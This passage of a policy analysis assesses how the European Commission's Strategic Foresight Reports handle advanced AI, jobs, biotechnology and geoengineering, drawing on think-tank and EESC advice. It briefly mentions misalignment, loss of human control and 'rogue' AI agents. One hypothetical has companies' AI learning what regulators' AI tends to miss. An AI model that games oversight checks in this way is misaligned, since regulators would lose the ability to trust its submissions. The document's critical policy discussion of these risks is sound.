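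No one appears to have systematically and independently evaluated how the Strategic Foresight Reports have affected decisions. Renda and colleagues have the broadest evidence, but they worked for the Commission and studied only one stage of lawmaking. No one seems to have traced what became of each recommendation in a foresight report.

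## How well do the reports treat advanced AI and other disruptive technology?

The 2025 report contains a good deal about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. The European Commission expects AI to affect every area of human activity, and mentions it in connection with science, security, jobs, schools and elections. The Commission calls for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but does not describe any of these scenarios.

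| Subject | What the Commission covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of progress | New technologies are spreading fast, and few have become popular as quickly as AI | How capable AI might be by 2030 or 2040, and what would show that progress was speeding up |
| Highly capable autonomous systems | "Autonomous surveillance", as one use of AI | AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision |
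| Loss of human control | One mention each of "misalignment" and "superintelligence" | What the words mean, how people might lose control, and what the EU would do |
| Misuse | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes, interference in elections | How near or how likely each threat is |
| Jobs | Disruption of the labour market, retraining, AI literacy | Which jobs, how many and by when |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | American control of cloud services, the dominance of a few AI companies, the case for European models and data centres | What the EU would do if a supplier cut it off |

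The Commission is most specific about misuse. It warns that AI can give many people capabilities that only governments or experts used to have. For this it cites, in a footnote, *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also writes there that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Foresight is supposed to deal with uncertain possibilities that would matter a great deal, so the Commission could have examined this one without accepting Amodei's forecast.

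The report has much less on loss of control. Misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, appears in a recommendation to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models. Superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost everything, is in a list of controversial technologies, alongside human augmentation and advanced ocean exploration. Space was limited in a sixteen-page report, but the Commission included a box on deep-sea life and underground microbes.

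Even so, the Commission's treatment of AI had improved a lot in two years. The European Commission's *2023 Strategic Foresight Report* (2023), published seven months after ChatGPT's release, mentions AI by name only three times in twenty pages: as a tool for spreading disinformation, as an opportunity and a challenge for teachers, and as a technology on which the EU should form international alliances. The theme that year was sustainability, which partly excuses the gap. But the chapter on skills doesn't discuss the work that AI might take over, even though it includes an estimate that the hydrogen fuel cell industry will need 180,000 trained workers by 2030.

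### What the Centre for Future Generations advised

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank whose paper on AI and jobs the Commission cited, sent advice before both the 2025 and 2026 reports. It works to draw policymakers' attention to advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the nervous system) and climate intervention, so it predictably wanted more coverage of all four. Its submissions predate the reports and so don't assess them, but they show what advice the Commission could have used.

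The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Commission’s call for evidence*, written for the 2025 report, is less about AI than one might expect. The centre mainly wants investment in AI, including a "CERN for AI", a European research institute modelled on the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The paper does not discuss AI agents or loss of control.

Its plans for the other technologies are more detailed. For biotechnology, it proposes a network of "biofoundries", automated laboratories that could produce vaccines and other biological products on demand. It would apply strict biosecurity rules only to high-risk work, such as experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, and make approval easier for the rest. For neurotechnology, it recommends long-term studies of the effects on mental health and children's cognitive development. For solar geoengineering, it recommends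 a public register of research and a monitoring system to detect anyone spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It warns that a country that started spraying might have to continue for decades or even centuries, which would leave later generations little choice.

The European Commission took up the centre's subjects more than its proposals. It included boxes on geoengineering and nervous-system data and supported international governance of geoengineering, but left out the proposed register and monitoring system. On AI, it praised "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing AI models, but did not mention the proposed research institute. Biotechnology got the weakest treatment, since the Commission lists it among the technologies that will be influential in the next decade but does not mention biofoundries.

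The centre may not be the reason the two documents overlap. The boxes drew on ESPAS's horizon scanning, and the Commission's own scientific advisers had published advice on geoengineering in 2024. The clearest sign of the centre's influence is still the footnote citing its paper on jobs.

### Probabilities and early warnings

The Centre for Future Generations also wanted the Commission to change how it does foresight. It mainly asked that foresight staff turn vague uncertainties into probabilities, which people can compare and later check, and use tools such as fault trees.

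A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose the failure is that European hospitals no longer have an AI model to read their scans. This would happen if they lost access to their current model and had no substitute ready. They could lose access if the American government restricted exports or the supplier went bankrupt. By estimating the probability of each event, officials could see whether it would help more to negotiate with Washington or to pay for a second model.

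This departs from the usual view that nobody can give reliable probabilities for the distant future. The centre answers that it wants a clear account of what would lead to what, not certain predictions. Giving probabilities works well for the next two or three years, since forecasters can soon check their errors and improve. For 2040, a precise figure might only make a guess look reliable. The tree would still be useful without the numbers, because it shows that a substitute protects the hospitals however they lose the first model.

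The centre's proposal for early-warning systems is easier to defend. According to the centre, a panel of experts advising the G7 found that economists' projections of AI's effect on growth differ by factors of 10 or even 100. Averaging them would be pointless, but the Commission could decide in advance which figures it would use to judge which projections were right. It might track vacancies for junior accountants, for example, and agree on what it would do if they fell by half within a year. In its 2025 report, the Commission agrees that early warning "must be further strengthened", but it is referring to crises in general and suggests no indicators for AI.

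The centre also asked foresight staff to evaluate whether their past work had proved useful, and asked the Commission to hire more technologists. Neither request appears in the 2025 report. The Commission did promise to integrate foresight tools fully into policymaking, which is close to another of the centre's requests, but it had been making similar promises since 2020.

### Catching up or setting the rules

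In its January 2026 *Call for evidence for the EU’s Strategic Foresight Report 2026*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe could lose access to the most advanced AI models if tensions with the United States and China escalate. It suggests that the EU use its single market as leverage, so that a company wanting to sell there might have to guarantee supply. Such a guarantee would not bind the company's government, so it would be of little help if the US government stopped the exports.

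The centre also wants Europe to invest in hardware that would let countries verify whether others were keeping to an agreement on AI. Cheating would otherwise be hard to detect, because the critical parts of AI development happen in software that outsiders cannot see. Both proposals draw on the centre's own AI scenarios, in which suppliers become unfriendly or rival powers want to cooperate but do not trust each other. The centre asked what Europe would need to have ready in such futures, an exercise the Commission could have done in a page or two.

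The submission also covers technology more broadly. The centre wants the EU to speed up protective technologies, such as systems for detecting new pathogens, so that they arrive before the dangers they are meant to counter. It uses geoengineering as a test case for European leadership, noting that a Swiss-led proposal for an international scientific assessment failed in 2024. It also asks the Commission to turn fairness between generations into concrete guidance. For instance, a data centre with a 30-year lease and a connection to a fossil-fuelled grid would leave the next generation with a problem that today's officials could still avoid.

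The Centre for Future Generations thinks Europe's advantage lies in designing ways to monitor and govern powerful AI, not in building the most powerful systems. The EESC worries more about falling behind. It complains that the Commission does not explicitly acknowledge that the EU lags in some areas of innovation, or explore the consequences. The Commission discusses the risks of new technologies, but the committee thinks it neglects the risk of failing to develop and scale them. The committee wants future reports to outline specific ways to close the gaps.

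The Commission had admitted some of the weaknesses, including European entrepreneurs' reliance on bank loans and their limited access to risk capital, but the EESC is right that it did not follow them through. The question has since become more urgent. An EU envoy thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months left in the AI race, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), published on 30 November. Officials sometimes set deadlines like this to get attention, and this one may be wrong. If it is right, Europe has until the middle of 2028 at the latest, and a vision for 2040 is not much help in deciding what to do before then.

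Scenarios would help because the two strategies fail in different futures. If progress in AI slows down, European companies may have time to catch up, and public money for their models could be well spent. If it speeds up, they may never catch up, and guarantees of supply would matter more. The owners of the most powerful systems might also stop caring much about EU rules, which would be a problem for the centre's strategy. The Commission recommends both building European models and setting global standards. Doing both may be right, but the Commission does not explain how to divide the money between them or what would make it change its approach.

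The EESC also asks for policies that could cope with a technological disruption more extreme than any the Commission anticipates, but it gives few details. One of its examples of an unlikely shock is the emergence of a "tech titan", but the Commission already sees a "new global oligarchy" in which a few technology billionaires have growing influence on politics.

A better idea from the EESC is to test whether the EU's own administration could absorb massive technological change, including the use of AI in regulatory and executive work. In 2029, for example, chemical companies might use AI to write their applications for approval and send the EU's agencies ten times as many as before. If officials read them all themselves, the queue could stretch for years. If they use AI to help, someone has to notice when the companies' AI has learned what the agencies' AI tends to miss. The agencies could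 run a small version of this test now, with a few hundred old applications.

In its opinion, the committee names AI only in that paragraph on the administration. It does not raise the possibility that people could lose control of AI, so on this point it is no more thorough than the Commission.

### How much should a broad report cover?

The Commission can fairly reply that a short report on the whole of the EU's resilience has no room to treat each technology in depth. It also studies emerging technology elsewhere. The JRC's FUTURINNOV project looks for promising new technologies on behalf of the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups and research. In the 2025 report, the Commission cites a separate study of what new technologies could mean for the EU's internal security. It also praises the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for AI developers published two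 months earlier. The code lists loss of control among the main risks to manage and is a good starting point for understanding how the EU handles that risk today.

Specialists in one technology are not well placed to work out how it would change everything else in the report. A broad report should do that, but the Commission didn't do it for AI. It expects the shrinking working-age population to strain the labour market and public budgets, and says the EU will need regular migration. Elsewhere it expects AI to disrupt the labour market, but it never connects that disruption to its predictions about the workforce, budgets and migration.

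If AI only makes nurses and builders a little more productive, the shortage of workers will remain. If it takes over most office work by 2035, Europe could have too few carers and too many accountants. Governments could also collect less tax on wages, and people could retrain for jobs that disappear before they finish the course. The Commission recommends large-scale retraining without considering which of these futures it would suit. Two paragraphs on this would have improved the report more than a longer description of the technology. The UK government had already set a precedent by publishing five AI scenarios in 2023.

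The Commission has since paid more attention to autonomous systems, and its 2027 work programme names "rogue artificial intelligence agents" among current threats. But a foresight report that it published only fourteen months earlier left out AI agents, even though the report looked ahead to 2040. Companies were already selling agents by then, and the Commission could easily have asked what might happen if they became far more capable.
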